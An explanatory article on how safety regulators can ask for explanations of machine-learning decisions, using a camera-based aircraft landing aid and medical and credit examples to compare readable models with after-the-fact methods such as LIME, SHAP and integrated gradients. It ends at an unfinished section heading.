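# Explaining machine-learning decisions to safety regulators

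## What a safety regulator asks of a learned model

Machine-learning programs get their behaviour from examples instead of from instructions that a programmer writes. Safety regulators, the public bodies that decide whether an aircraft or a medical device may go into use, built their procedures around conventional software, whose makers can explain any output. There is no established method for reliably explaining the outputs of large neural networks, the most capable kind of learned program. Regulators have to decide what to ask for instead, or whether to keep such systems out of jobs where a wrong output could kill someone.

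In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) works through the example of a landing aid that the company Daedalean developed for private and other light aircraft. The system's only external sensor is a camera on the aircraft's nose. In daylight and clear weather, the system identifies the hard-surface runways in view, and the pilot selects one. During the final descent, a cockpit display shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the intended glide path, with an estimate of the uncertainty and a flag for whether the output is valid. The pilot still flies the landing. Ordinary software prepares the image, a neural network finds the runway in it, and ordinary software smooths the results over time.

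### How the network gets its behaviour

The network receives an image 512 pixels wide and 512 high, with three colour values per pixel, so its input is a list of 786,432 numbers. In its simplest form, the output is eight numbers, the horizontal and vertical position of each of the runway's four corners. The network computes the output from the input in layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers *x* and computes max(0, *Wx* + *b*), where *W* is a table of numbers called weights and *b* is a list of offsets. The next layer does the same to the result. The weights and offsets are the network's parameters. Image networks commonly have millions of parameters, and large language models have billions.

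The network's weights start out more or less random, so its first guesses are too. People mark the four corners by hand in a large collection of photographs. A training program then runs the network on these pictures and computes the loss *L*, for instance the average squared distance between the guessed corners and the marked ones. For each weight *w*, the program computes ∂*L*/∂*w*, the rate at which *L* would change if *w* rose slightly. It replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂*L*/∂*w*, where η is a small step size, and repeats this process many thousands of times until the loss stops falling. Then the developers freeze the weights, test the network on pictures they held back from training, and load it onto the aircraft.

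Developers who train a network to recognise runways never write a rule for what a runway looks like, because they could not write one that was good enough. An engineer could write a rule that looks for two long edges converging towards the horizon, then for painted stripes between them. Engineers worked this way for years, but Airbus' *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* explains that they gave it up because hand-written rules are too brittle outside controlled settings. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) describes the alternative as functions "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

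### Where the trace from requirement to code breaks

Airborne software normally has to satisfy DO-178C, an industry standard that aviation authorities accept as one way to gain approval. *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) summarizes the standard's principle as requiring developers to trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code.

Part of the landing aid fits this well. Suppose the system must mark its output invalid when the picture is too dark. An engineer breaks that down into low-level requirements (measure the average brightness, compare it with a threshold, set a flag), a programmer writes a few lines of code for each, and a tester prepares dark and bright pictures. An inspector can start at any of these steps and trace the chain in either direction. If a line of code has no requirement above it, someone has to explain why it is in the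 aircraft.

Now suppose another requirement is that the system shall place the runway's corners within a few pixels of their true position. Engineers can still write this requirement down and test against it, but they can't trace it to individual weights. A training algorithm set those weights, and in practice nobody can match a weight's value to the job it does. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) call this the traceability issue in *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. The industry committee drafting a standard for learned aviation systems identifies the same problem in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of that draft. The committee contrasts software designed "by humans for humans" with a low-level design that a machine develops and that does not trace directly to functional needs.

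One cross-check on testing is also nearly useless for a neural network. Under DO-178C, testers measure how much of the code their tests have exercised, because code that no test reaches may do something nobody intended. A network's code is a short loop of multiplications and additions that runs in full for every picture. Dmitriev and colleagues cite a case in which one randomly chosen input covered 100 per cent of the code. An inspector learns almost nothing from that score, because any unintended behaviour is in the weights.

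The link between requirement and implementation breaks because, for a learned model, it is statistical. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), a comparison of aviation certification with AI governance, quotes this point from an earlier study by EASA and Daedalean. The paper also blames the break partly on non-determinism, as though a trained network might give different outputs for the same picture, but this is mistaken for the landing aid. With its weights frozen, the network is fixed arithmetic and gives the same corners for the same picture, apart from rounding differences between processors. Training makes it likely that the network will do well on pictures resembling those in the training set, and how likely depends on the data. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of civil aviation chiefs, therefore holds that nobody can separate a model's behaviour from the data and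 learning process behind it. The agency proposes replacing the broken link with learning assurance, which is documented control of data, training and testing that gives confidence in a learned model.

Existing rules can accommodate a learned model if its function is unimportant. DO-178C sorts software into five levels, from A, where failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. Dmitriev and colleagues treat the trained network as the set of low-level requirements. At Level D the standard has no objectives for those requirements, so nobody has to trace the weights. This reading seems sound, but it leaves the weights untraced and works only because little depends on the software. The landing aid is a harder case. EASA judges that it could contribute to failures up to "hazardous", the second most severe category, which would ordinarily point to Level B unless other equipment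 provides part of the protection. Yet under the 2024 guidance the agency would at first accept no learned component at Level A or B, and the SAE International and EUROCAE draft covers nothing above Level C. Research has gone further than approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026) addresses a runway system at Level A.

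### What counts as an explanation

Without the trace, a regulator needs another way to learn why the system does what it does, but the terms for discussing this are used inconsistently. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, found no commonly agreed definition of explainability among financial authorities and international bodies. It defines explainability as the extent to which someone can tell a person why a model produced a given output. Following IBM, it defines interpretability as the extent to which a person can understand how the model works inside. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the words the other way round, with explainability concerning the mechanism, or "how", and interpretability concerning the meaning of the output, or "why".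 An authority that receives an application for an "interpretable" system should find out which usage the applicant follows.

The landing network is a black-box model, meaning that people cannot follow its computation even when they can see all of it. Daedalean's engineers can print every weight, but Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that such a printout, though technically a complete account of the decision, is useless to anyone who reads it. Readable models, by contrast, are simple enough for a person to follow the whole calculation. An example is a short decision tree (a chain of yes-or-no questions leading to an answer). Black-box models are usually given an after-the-fact explanation, which a separate method produces once the model has run. One common form is a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the credit for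 the output. For the landing aid, this would be a heat map laid over the picture, brightest on the pixels that counted most.

A local explanation accounts for one output, such as where the network put the near left corner in a particular frame. A global explanation describes what the model does across all the inputs it may meet. Twenty heat maps centred on runway edges are local explanations, so they don't establish that the network always uses runway edges, though people are tempted to conclude that it does. Sheh and Monteath warn that an after-the-fact explanation may hold only for cases close to the one that prompted it, and that in general the only way to find out where it stops holding is to try more cases.

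Explanations also differ in whether they are true. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model actually did, and plausible if it sounds right. Sheh and Monteath observe that an unlimited number of explanations will fit any single decision, but only one matches the process that produced it, and the person receiving an explanation may be unable to tell whether it is that one. Suppose the landing aid places the start of the runway fifty metres too far along on a wet afternoon. "Glare on the wet surface" is a plausible reason, so the developers add pictures of wet runways to the training set. If the network had in fact mistaken a band of black tyre marks for the runway's edge, the developers have not fixed the fault but now believe they have.

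### Four occasions for asking why

EASA names four groups who need explanations in aviation: developers, certifiers, the crews and controllers who use the system, and the maintenance staff and investigators who examine it afterwards. Developers mostly want explanations for their own use or to satisfy a certifier. Financial and consumer regulators add a fifth group, the people affected by a decision. Leaving developers aside, there are four occasions on which someone asks for an explanation, and an explanation that is useful on one may be worthless on another.

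Before approval, the certifier is asking about every landing that aircraft with the system will ever make. If nearly all the training photographs show runways with fresh white stripes at the threshold, the network may come to depend on the stripes. It would then pass every test on pictures that contain stripes and fail at a country airfield where the paint has worn off. A good answer would identify what in the picture the network relies on and where it performs badly. It would also define the operational design domain, the conditions for which engineers design a system and a regulator approves it. Here, those conditions are ranges of altitude, distance, weather and light, and of the camera image's brightness and contrast. Several of the purposes EASA lists for explanation apply here, including establishing causal links between input and output and finding the model's boundaries. EASA also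 suggests asking what the system should not be used for. The answer has to be global and faithful because the certifier will rely on it for landings that nobody has flown yet.

A pilot on final approach has a few seconds to learn which runway the system has picked, how certain the position is, and whether present conditions lie inside the approved limits. An account of the network's layers would not help. An outline of the runway drawn over the camera image, with the uncertainty and validity flag beside it, provides much of this information, although it shows what the system has found and gives little indication of why. A clinician reading a scan that a model has marked as suspicious usually has minutes, and would want to see the region that drove the result and know whether the training data included similar patients. Sheh and Monteath think that a plausible explanation is enough for everyday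 users, such as the owner of a service robot that takes an odd route, and may even serve them better than a true one. That is hard to accept in a cockpit, where a pilot who hears a reassuring but false reason may continue an approach that called for a go-around. EASA already counts over-trust in system outputs among the problems that AI brings to aviation.

After an accident, an explanation no longer has to be quick, but it must be strictly true. Investigators first need the camera's pictures and the network's outputs, so somebody must have arranged to record them. A good explanation would then establish what in those pictures led to the wrong corners, and why the network responds to such pictures in that way. Sheh and Monteath separate these two questions and complain that most work on explanation deals only with how a model used its inputs, not with how training produced the model. That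 omission is serious for an investigator, because if the cause was a batch of wrongly marked corners in the training data, every aircraft with the same weights has the same fault. Operators who know the cause can also work out which other airfields to avoid until the developers have fixed it.

The remaining occasion is a challenge by someone whom a decision has harmed. The standard case is a refused loan, and the landing aid is a less natural example. Suppose an airline disciplines a pilot because the system's log shows that the aircraft was far off the glide path. The pilot wants to know what the system recorded, whether it was working within its limits at the time, and what would have had to be different for the log to show a normal approach. The last of these is a counterfactual explanation, which states the smallest change to the input that would have changed the output. The pilot also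 needs enough detail to show that the system was wrong, if it was, and the name of somebody with the power to correct the record. NIST ties openness about a system to this kind of redress. The OECD's principles, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report them, also focus on the affected person and call for information that is easy to understand. The pilot would get little help from a certifier's file on the network and needs a one-page answer, which would not be enough to get the system certified.

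Regulators, researchers and developers hold five different views on what to require of a learned model. The first is that regulators should insist on readable models where lives or livelihoods are at stake, so that nobody needs a separate explanation. The second is that developers may use a black box if they supply after-the-fact explanations of its outputs. The third, held by supporters of mechanistic interpretability (research that tries to work out a network's computation from its internal parts), is that regulators should look for evidence inside the network. The fourth is that regulators should judge a system more by how it behaves in testing and in service than by the reasons for its outputs. The fifth, which EASA follows in its objectives for aviation, is that the explanation required should depend on who is asking and what they need it for.

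## The case for requiring models that people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), makes the best-known argument for requiring readable models. She writes mainly about bail, medicine and credit, where the input is usually a table with a row for each person and a column for each fact, such as age or blood pressure.

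Her first premise is that an after-the-fact explanation of a black box must sometimes be wrong. She means an explanation that is itself a second, simpler model imitating the black box. If the two agreed on every case, the developer could discard the black box and use the simpler model instead, so they must disagree somewhere. If they agree on 90 per cent of cases, someone given the explanation for a single case cannot tell whether it is among the 10 per cent where they disagree.

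An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still give the wrong reasons for them. US courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin answers that age and criminal record correlate with race, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not use it.

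This premise is close to true by definition for explanations that are simplified copies of the black box. It does not cover a counterfactual such as "with $1,000 less debt you would have got the loan", which the lender can verify by running the black box again. Rudin instead objects that several counterfactuals may be true at once, and that the lender doesn't know which change would be easiest for the applicant. Only experiments can show how often real explanation methods mislead people.

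The second premise is that a readable model is its own explanation. The reviewer reads the calculation that produced the output, so the explanation cannot be unfaithful.

Critics mostly dispute the third premise, that on tables with meaningful columns a readable model is often about as accurate as a black box. Rudin draws partly on her own work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. The algorithms her team tried differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent, while reading the models and then correcting the data brought significant gains. She also reports that three rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest in Florida about as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because COMPAS is not a sophisticated learned model. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks people could read it if its owner did not keep it secret.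 A 2018 credit-scoring contest provides better evidence, because the organisers asked for a black box with an explanation attached and a readable model did just as well.

Rudin suggests two rules for regulators. The stricter rule would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The milder one would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Bank supervisors already tend to favor readable models, and *Interpretable (not just posthoc-explainable) medical claims modeling for discharge placement* cites US guidance on model risk as an example.

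### Trees, points and curves

A reviewer checks a whole decision tree by following every path from the first question to an output. A tree six questions deep has up to 64 such paths. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) limits its trees to that depth because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

A rule list is a tree with a single trunk: if this, then that; otherwise try the next rule. Rudin's three rules came from an algorithm that looks for the list with the lowest value of

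(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point.

Scoring systems give whole-number points for a few facts and convert the total into a risk. In one that Rudin helped to develop, a released prisoner gets one point for being 18 to 24, loses one for being 40 or over, and gets up to three for prior arrests. A total of −1 means an 11.9 per cent risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50 per cent and 4 means 95.3 per cent. A judge can see at once that the system gives a 20-year-old with no prior arrests a 50 per cent risk and a 45-year-old with none an 11.9 per cent risk, and can object to that.

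Generalised additive models are more flexible. They have the form

g(E[y]) = b0 + f1(x1) + ... + fk(xk)

Here y is the outcome, say 1 if a patient dies and 0 otherwise, so E[y] is the predicted probability of death. The inputs are x1 to xk, and b0 is a baseline. Each f is a curve, fitted to the data, that turns one input into a contribution to the risk. The function g converts the probability p to a scale where contributions can be added, usually the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression.

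A reviewer reads such a model one graph at a time. Because the model only adds the contributions together, the graph for age shows the full effect of age in the model for every patient. Developers can also include terms for pairs of inputs, which are shown as heat maps. The Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), a widely used version, builds its curves from many small decision trees.

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model that predicts the risk of death from pneumonia by adding up scores for individual features of a patient and for some pairs of features. The baseline score is about −2.2, a risk of 10 per cent. Being 86 adds 0.35, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1. If nothing else contributes, the total is at least −0.85, and 1/(1 + e^0.85) gives a risk of at least about 30 per cent. A doctor could do this calculation with a printout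 of the model's graphs and a calculator.

### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, a US project trained several kinds of model on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one dataset, their AUC (the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor) was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tried a program that learned readable rules, one of which was that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die.

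In the records, asthmatics with pneumonia did die less often than other patients, because hospitals had usually put them straight into intensive care, where the treatment was very effective. A model that rated them low-risk would recommend against admitting them, depriving them of the care that had kept them alive.

The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma column, but rejected the networks because they could not tell what other errors might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might have received extra care, as asthma patients had, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowers risk, because they could correct the error by changing the weight for asthma.

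Two decades later Caruana and colleagues trained their additive model on one of the project's datasets, with 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk. A reviewer can set the asthma term to zero, or redraw its graph so that asthma raises the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason, and the original researchers had not noticed either effect. The heart-rate graph had an odd shape because no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120; hospital staff had apparently entered normal rates as zero. The model was at least as accurate as the alternatives, with an AUC of 0.857, against 0.849 for boosted trees (many small trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before), 0.846 for a random forest (an average of many trees) and 0.843 for logistic regression.

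A test score would never have exposed the asthma rule. The test patients with asthma had also received intensive care, so the rule was correct on their records, and any model that used it scored better. This is the strongest argument for readable models, because it applies however good the black box's results are. But the reader has to know enough medicine to notice that a graph looks wrong, and the first team overlooked lung disease and chest pain even though some of its models were readable. The records also cannot show what happens to asthmatics whom a hospital sends home, so a doctor who redraws the curve has to get the numbers from elsewhere.

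### Whether a readable model is there to be found

Rudin's general reason for expecting accurate, readable models to exist is that a finite dataset rarely singles out one best model. Random forests and neural networks often score about the same on tabular data although they compute different things, which suggests that a great many models do nearly as well as the best. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably includes models that a simple model can approximate closely, and that simple model then belongs to the set too.

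Rudin offers this argument as a hypothesis, and each of its steps is only probable. An awkward consequence is that requiring the readable model can change who gets bail or a hospital bed, because two models with the same average accuracy may disagree about particular people. Rudin regards having a choice between such models as an advantage, since experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them.

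Studies of tabular data mostly support her. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven additive models with seven common alternatives on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. A 2025 systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, found that neither type of model consistently performed better across published studies. Neural networks tended to do better with more data and more inputs, though their lead shrank over time.

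How much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model depends heavily on the dataset and on which readable model is tested. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, tested several on six datasets. For predicting bicycle rentals, the typical error was 142 for linear regression, 100 for an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with a separate curve for each input, and 49 for an EBM that also had terms for pairs of inputs. The better of two black boxes, a neural network and boosted trees, had an error of 41. On a diabetes dataset, the EBM with pair terms did slightly better than both, with an AUC of 0.831 against about 0.824. Billa and colleagues compared only readable methods, on 216 datasets. For predicting quantities, EBMs and short learned formulas ranked highest, while linear models ranked near the bottom. A study that uses linear regression as its only readable model will therefore overestimate the accuracy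 lost by requiring readability.

Current leaderboards look worse for Rudin. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark that its organisers keep updating, rates methods on the Elo scale used in chess, with a standard random forest fixed at 1,000. *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) lists the EBM among the methods compared there, but black boxes hold the top places. The newest are networks that developers train in advance on huge numbers of tables, often artificial ones, and then apply to a new table without retraining. One of these, described in *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), scored 1,676 but came only eleventh of 99. By the usual Elo formula, it should beat the standard random forest on about 98 tables in 100. Black boxes now usually win on tables, but Elo counts a win in the third decimal place as much as a large one, so the ratings don't show whether the margin would matter to a patient.

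Requiring a readable model would sometimes mean giving up accuracy. *Stop comparing spells*, a defence of readable methods in medicine, gives the hypothetical example of a model with five well-understood inputs that catches 75 per cent of impending cardiac arrests, and a black box that catches 85 per cent. Out of 1,000 arrests, the black box would warn doctors of 100 more. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* reports the view that doctors must use whatever leads to the best outcomes on average, opaque or not. *Stop comparing spells* replies that such gaps often reflect too little effort spent on the readable model. That may be true, but a regulator still has to decide what to do when that effort has failed to close the gap. The asthma case suggests a better reply. Detection rates on old records don't show whether patients would do better, so the extra 100 warnings are a forecast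 until a trial shows that the black box saves lives in use. If a trial does show this, refusing the black box becomes very hard to justify.

### Long models, pictures and language

A model can have a readable form and still be too long to read. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It matched boosted trees, with an AUC of 0.783, but had 4,456 terms. Rudin herself cites the finding that people can handle about seven things at once. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, name size as one of the main reasons deep networks are opaque. Size also makes a long additive model hard to understand, though each of its graphs has a meaning on its own, unlike a single network weight. Koike adds that the curves in an EBM are often too jagged to check against what experts know, and proposes building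 models from a few smooth hills instead. A model with fifteen hills predicted bicycle rentals with an error of 66, worse than the EBM with pair terms.

One reply is to show people only the part of the model that concerns them. Caruana and colleagues rank their model's terms by how much each adds to one patient's risk, and usually fewer than 100 matter. Rudin describes a lending model with hundreds of possible grounds for refusal, each sufficient on its own, so the applicant needs to see only one. Both methods serve the doctor or the applicant better than the certifier, who has to judge the whole model. Even a short path through a decision tree can mislead, because, as *No silver bullet* points out, many of the conditions along it may have made no difference to the output. A program can remove these conditions quickly and exactly, but the reader is then relying on a computed explanation rather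 than on reading the model directly.

Rudin's position is harder to maintain for pictures, sound and language. Even a short list of rules about individual pixels would mean nothing to a reader, and she accepts that the choice of algorithm affects accuracy much more here than on tables. For pictures, she proposes a network that compares parts of a new image with parts of training images. It classifies a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, for example, by adding up how closely the head, throat and feathers resemble stored examples. Rudin reports accuracy close to that of the ordinary networks from which her colleagues built these. The reviewer can read the final sum, but the layers that determine whether two patches count as similar are as opaque as those of an ordinary network. In the landing aid, such a design could show that a patch of the camera image matched a stored runway threshold, but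 not whether the match rested on the painted stripes or on the tyre marks beside them.

Rudin's stricter rule bans a black box only where an equally good readable model exists. It would therefore allow large neural networks for language, where no readable model performs nearly as well, and probably Daedalean's landing aid too. Her milder rule would require Daedalean to try readable alternatives and publish how well they performed.

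## The case for explaining a black box after the fact

Because the most accurate models are now usually black boxes, supporters of after-the-fact explanation would keep them and add a method for identifying what drove each output. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) agree with Rudin that a simple model is its own best explanation, but argue that explaining a complex model requires a simpler one that approximates it. On this view, a regulator could learn which parts of the image the landing aid used without making Daedalean replace its network with a less accurate one.

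Many of these methods are also practical because they only need to run the model on chosen inputs. They therefore work on any type of model and let the company keep its design secret. Some financial authorities are open to this approach. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest letting banks use complex models that perform better, with safeguards and with limits on their use in calculating regulatory capital. They also cite guidance from international insurance supervisors that would let an insurer deploy a complex system if it also deploys explanation tools.

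### Fitting a simple model near one case

One of the tools the insurance guidance names is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* Suppose a certifier wants to know why the landing network put the runway's near left corner where it did in one frame. A program divides the frame into, say, 50 patches of similar neighbouring pixels and makes several thousand copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the network on every copy and records where the corner goes. Then it fits a linear model

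g(z) = w0 + w1z1 + ... + w50z50

where each z is 1 if the patch is visible and 0 if it is grey. The fit minimises the squared difference between g and the network's output, and copies that resemble the original frame count for more. To keep the explanation short, the program allows only about ten patches to have a weight other than zero. Those patches are the explanation.

The certifier learns which parts of this picture, if removed, would change where the model places the corner. Each explanation requires running the model thousands of times. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

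"Why Should I Trust You?" also describes two ways the method can fail. It can't explain a model that labels every sepia photograph "retro", because the sepia is in every patch and remains when some patches are hidden. If the model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the case in question, no linear model will be faithful there. The developers can at least measure how badly the linear model fits the copies with greyed-out patches and report that figure with the explanation.

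Ribeiro and colleagues add a procedure to give an overview of the whole model. It picks a few cases whose explanations together cover the most important features with little repetition, but these cases are still only a sample.

### Sharing out the credit

LIME's weights depend on how quickly the program discounts copies that differ from the original, and the user has to choose that. Lundberg and Lee replaced the choice with a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings. Start from a baseline in which every input is missing, add the inputs one at a time, and credit each with the change in the output when it arrives. Then average over every possible order of arrival. For input i, this gives

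φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, v(S) is the output when only the inputs in group S are present, and the sum runs over every group S that leaves out i. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee call their version SHAP. They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only Shapley's rule meets three conditions. First, the shares and the baseline output must add up to the model's actual output. Second, a missing input must get nothing. Third, if the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whichever other inputs are present, its share must not fall. They also asked 52 people to divide $5 among three men who had scored 5, 4 and 0 and been paid for the highest score. Shapley's rule gives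 them $3, $2 and nothing, and people's answers were much closer to this split than to those of rival methods. This suggests the shares seem fair to people, which makes an explanation plausible but doesn't make it faithful to the model.

The proof does not specify what it means for an input to be "missing". Most models cannot run with an input left out, so the software usually fills the gap with values from other cases, as if the inputs were unrelated. The model may then score a 19-year-old loan applicant with thirty years of employment. The alternative is to use only values that fit the known inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches give the same values only when the inputs are independent, which they seldom are. Two competent analysts can therefore publish different SHAP values for the same decision, and a regulator who receives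 them should ask how the analyst filled the gaps.

Exact values also take a lot of computation, because M inputs form 2^M groups. Twenty inputs form about a million groups, and the landing network's 786,432 inputs form far too many to test. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose method tests a sample of groups and estimates the shares with a weighted regression much like LIME's. For models built from decision trees, a fast algorithm computes the exact values.

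### Two cars with equal shares

Suppose an "AND car" brakes only if its camera and radar both report an obstacle, and an "OR car" brakes if either does. Both sensors report an obstacle, so both cars brake. Braking counts as 1 and not braking as 0, and the baseline is when neither sensor reports an obstacle. The two sensor reports can be added to this baseline in only two orders.

| Order of arrival | AND car: camera adds | AND car: radar adds | OR car: camera adds | OR car: radar adds |
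|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, then radar | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Radar, then camera | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The formula gives the same result. Each group has a weight of 1/2, so the camera's share is

½ [v(camera) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(both) − v(radar)]

which is ½(0 − 0) + ½(1 − 0) = ½ for the AND car and ½(1 − 0) + ½(1 − 1) = ½ for the OR car. The radar's share is the same by symmetry.

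Now the radar fails and reports nothing. The AND car does not brake and the OR car does.

A regulator can learn from the equal shares that both sensors influenced the decision equally and that together they account for the whole change from not braking to braking. This is useful because a radar that the car had learned to ignore would have had a share of zero. But the regulator cannot learn whether one sensor backs up the other, or which car would brake for a false alarm from the radar alone. The shares are correct for both cars, but they are averages, and averaging removes the difference between the cars.

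Whether LIME separates the cars depends on how it counts the combinations of sensor reports. If it counts all four equally, it also gives each sensor a weight of 1/2 in both cars. If it counts almost only the combinations nearest to the actual one, the weights approach 1 in the AND car and 0 in the OR car. A careless reader could take those zeros to mean that the OR car braked for no reason.

An analyst who suspects the problem can work around it. Sarpong and Commey show, with a function equivalent to the AND car, that the shares change with the baseline. If the baseline is "camera reports, radar silent", the radar's share is 1 in the AND car and, by the same arithmetic, 0 in the OR car. The analyst can also compute an interaction between the sensors, v(both) − v(camera) − v(radar) + v(neither). This is +1 for the AND car, which needs both sensors, and −1 for the OR car, which needs only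 one. But 20 inputs have 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, so somebody has to decide which to examine. With only two sensors, it is simpler to switch off the radar and see what happens.

### Gradients for pictures

For images, one kind of feature attribution needs much less computation. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) compute how fast the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. The result is a saliency map, where each pixel's brightness is the largest of the rates for its three colour values. The map takes a single backward pass through the network, so a cockpit computer could probably produce one for every frame.

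A saliency map shows where a tiny change to the input would most affect the output, which may have little to do with what the network relied on. If a model's output is min(x, 1) and x is 2, the output is 1, and it would fall to 0 if x fell to 0. But the curve is flat at x = 2, so the saliency of x is zero. A network's output often flattens like this once the evidence is strong. A row of bright threshold stripes could push the landing network's output so far into a flat region that small changes to the stripes had no effect, and the map would be dark where the stripes are.

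Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) proposed a remedy, integrated gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The program starts from a baseline picture x′, usually all black, and moves in a straight line to the real picture x, measuring the gradient along the way. Pixel value i gets

(x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real picture. For min(x, 1) with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the journey and 0 for the second half. The average is 1/2, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up in this way, which gives developers a check on the calculation.

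Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations were usually enough. Shapley values need far more computation here. Adding the landing aid's pixels one at a time, in just one order, would take 262,144 runs of the network, mostly on incomplete images unlike anything in its training.

The choice of baseline can hide a fault. With a black baseline, x_i − x′_i is zero for any black pixel, so that pixel gets no credit even if it affected the network's output. If the landing network had treated black tyre marks as the edge of the runway, the marks would get almost no credit in the explanation. A developer could repeat the calculation with a blurred or average picture as the baseline, but would first need a reason to doubt the original explanation.

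Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, integrated gradients, does not address interactions between inputs or the network's logic. Applied to smooth versions of the two cars, x1x2 for AND and x1 + x2 − x1x2 for OR, it assigns each input 1/2 in both cases. Schuster and Boge propose trusting an explanation more when several methods agree on it, if each method is also consistent across similar cases. Here Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same values, but the regulator still cannot tell which car will stop when the radar fails.

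### Finding faults and comparing models

Defenders have good evidence that developers can use these methods to find faults in their models. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms in one molecule received identical credit, although the network should have treated them differently because they were bonded to different neighbours. The team traced this to a flaw in the network's design, which did not fully combine information about atoms and their bonds. Nobody had planted this fault as a test, and the explanation only had to look odd enough for an engineer to investigate.

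Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a faulty classifier. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible cue. After LIME highlighted the patches behind each prediction, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The improvement is large, but the fault was easy to see in a highlighted patch, and nearly half the students had suspected it without help.

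The same paper also shows that explanations can help people choose between models. A program for telling atheist from Christian newsgroup messages scored 94.0 per cent on messages held back for testing. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and occurred almost entirely in the atheist messages. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such clues, scored only 88.6 per cent. But on web pages about the same two subjects, the original scored 57.3 per cent and the second 69.0 per cent. Anyone choosing by the first set of test scores would have picked the worse program. People recruited online, with no expertise in machine learning, were good at choosing the better one after seeing explanations for a few messages. A simpler method of finding important words also helped them, though less than LIME.

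For a safety regulator, this is the most persuasive part of the case. The explanation only had to direct someone to a suspicious cue, not account for the whole model, and the test on new web pages could then confirm the suspicion. Using the same explanation to show that a model uses no bad cues would be much riskier, since the method may have missed one.

### Something the affected person can act on

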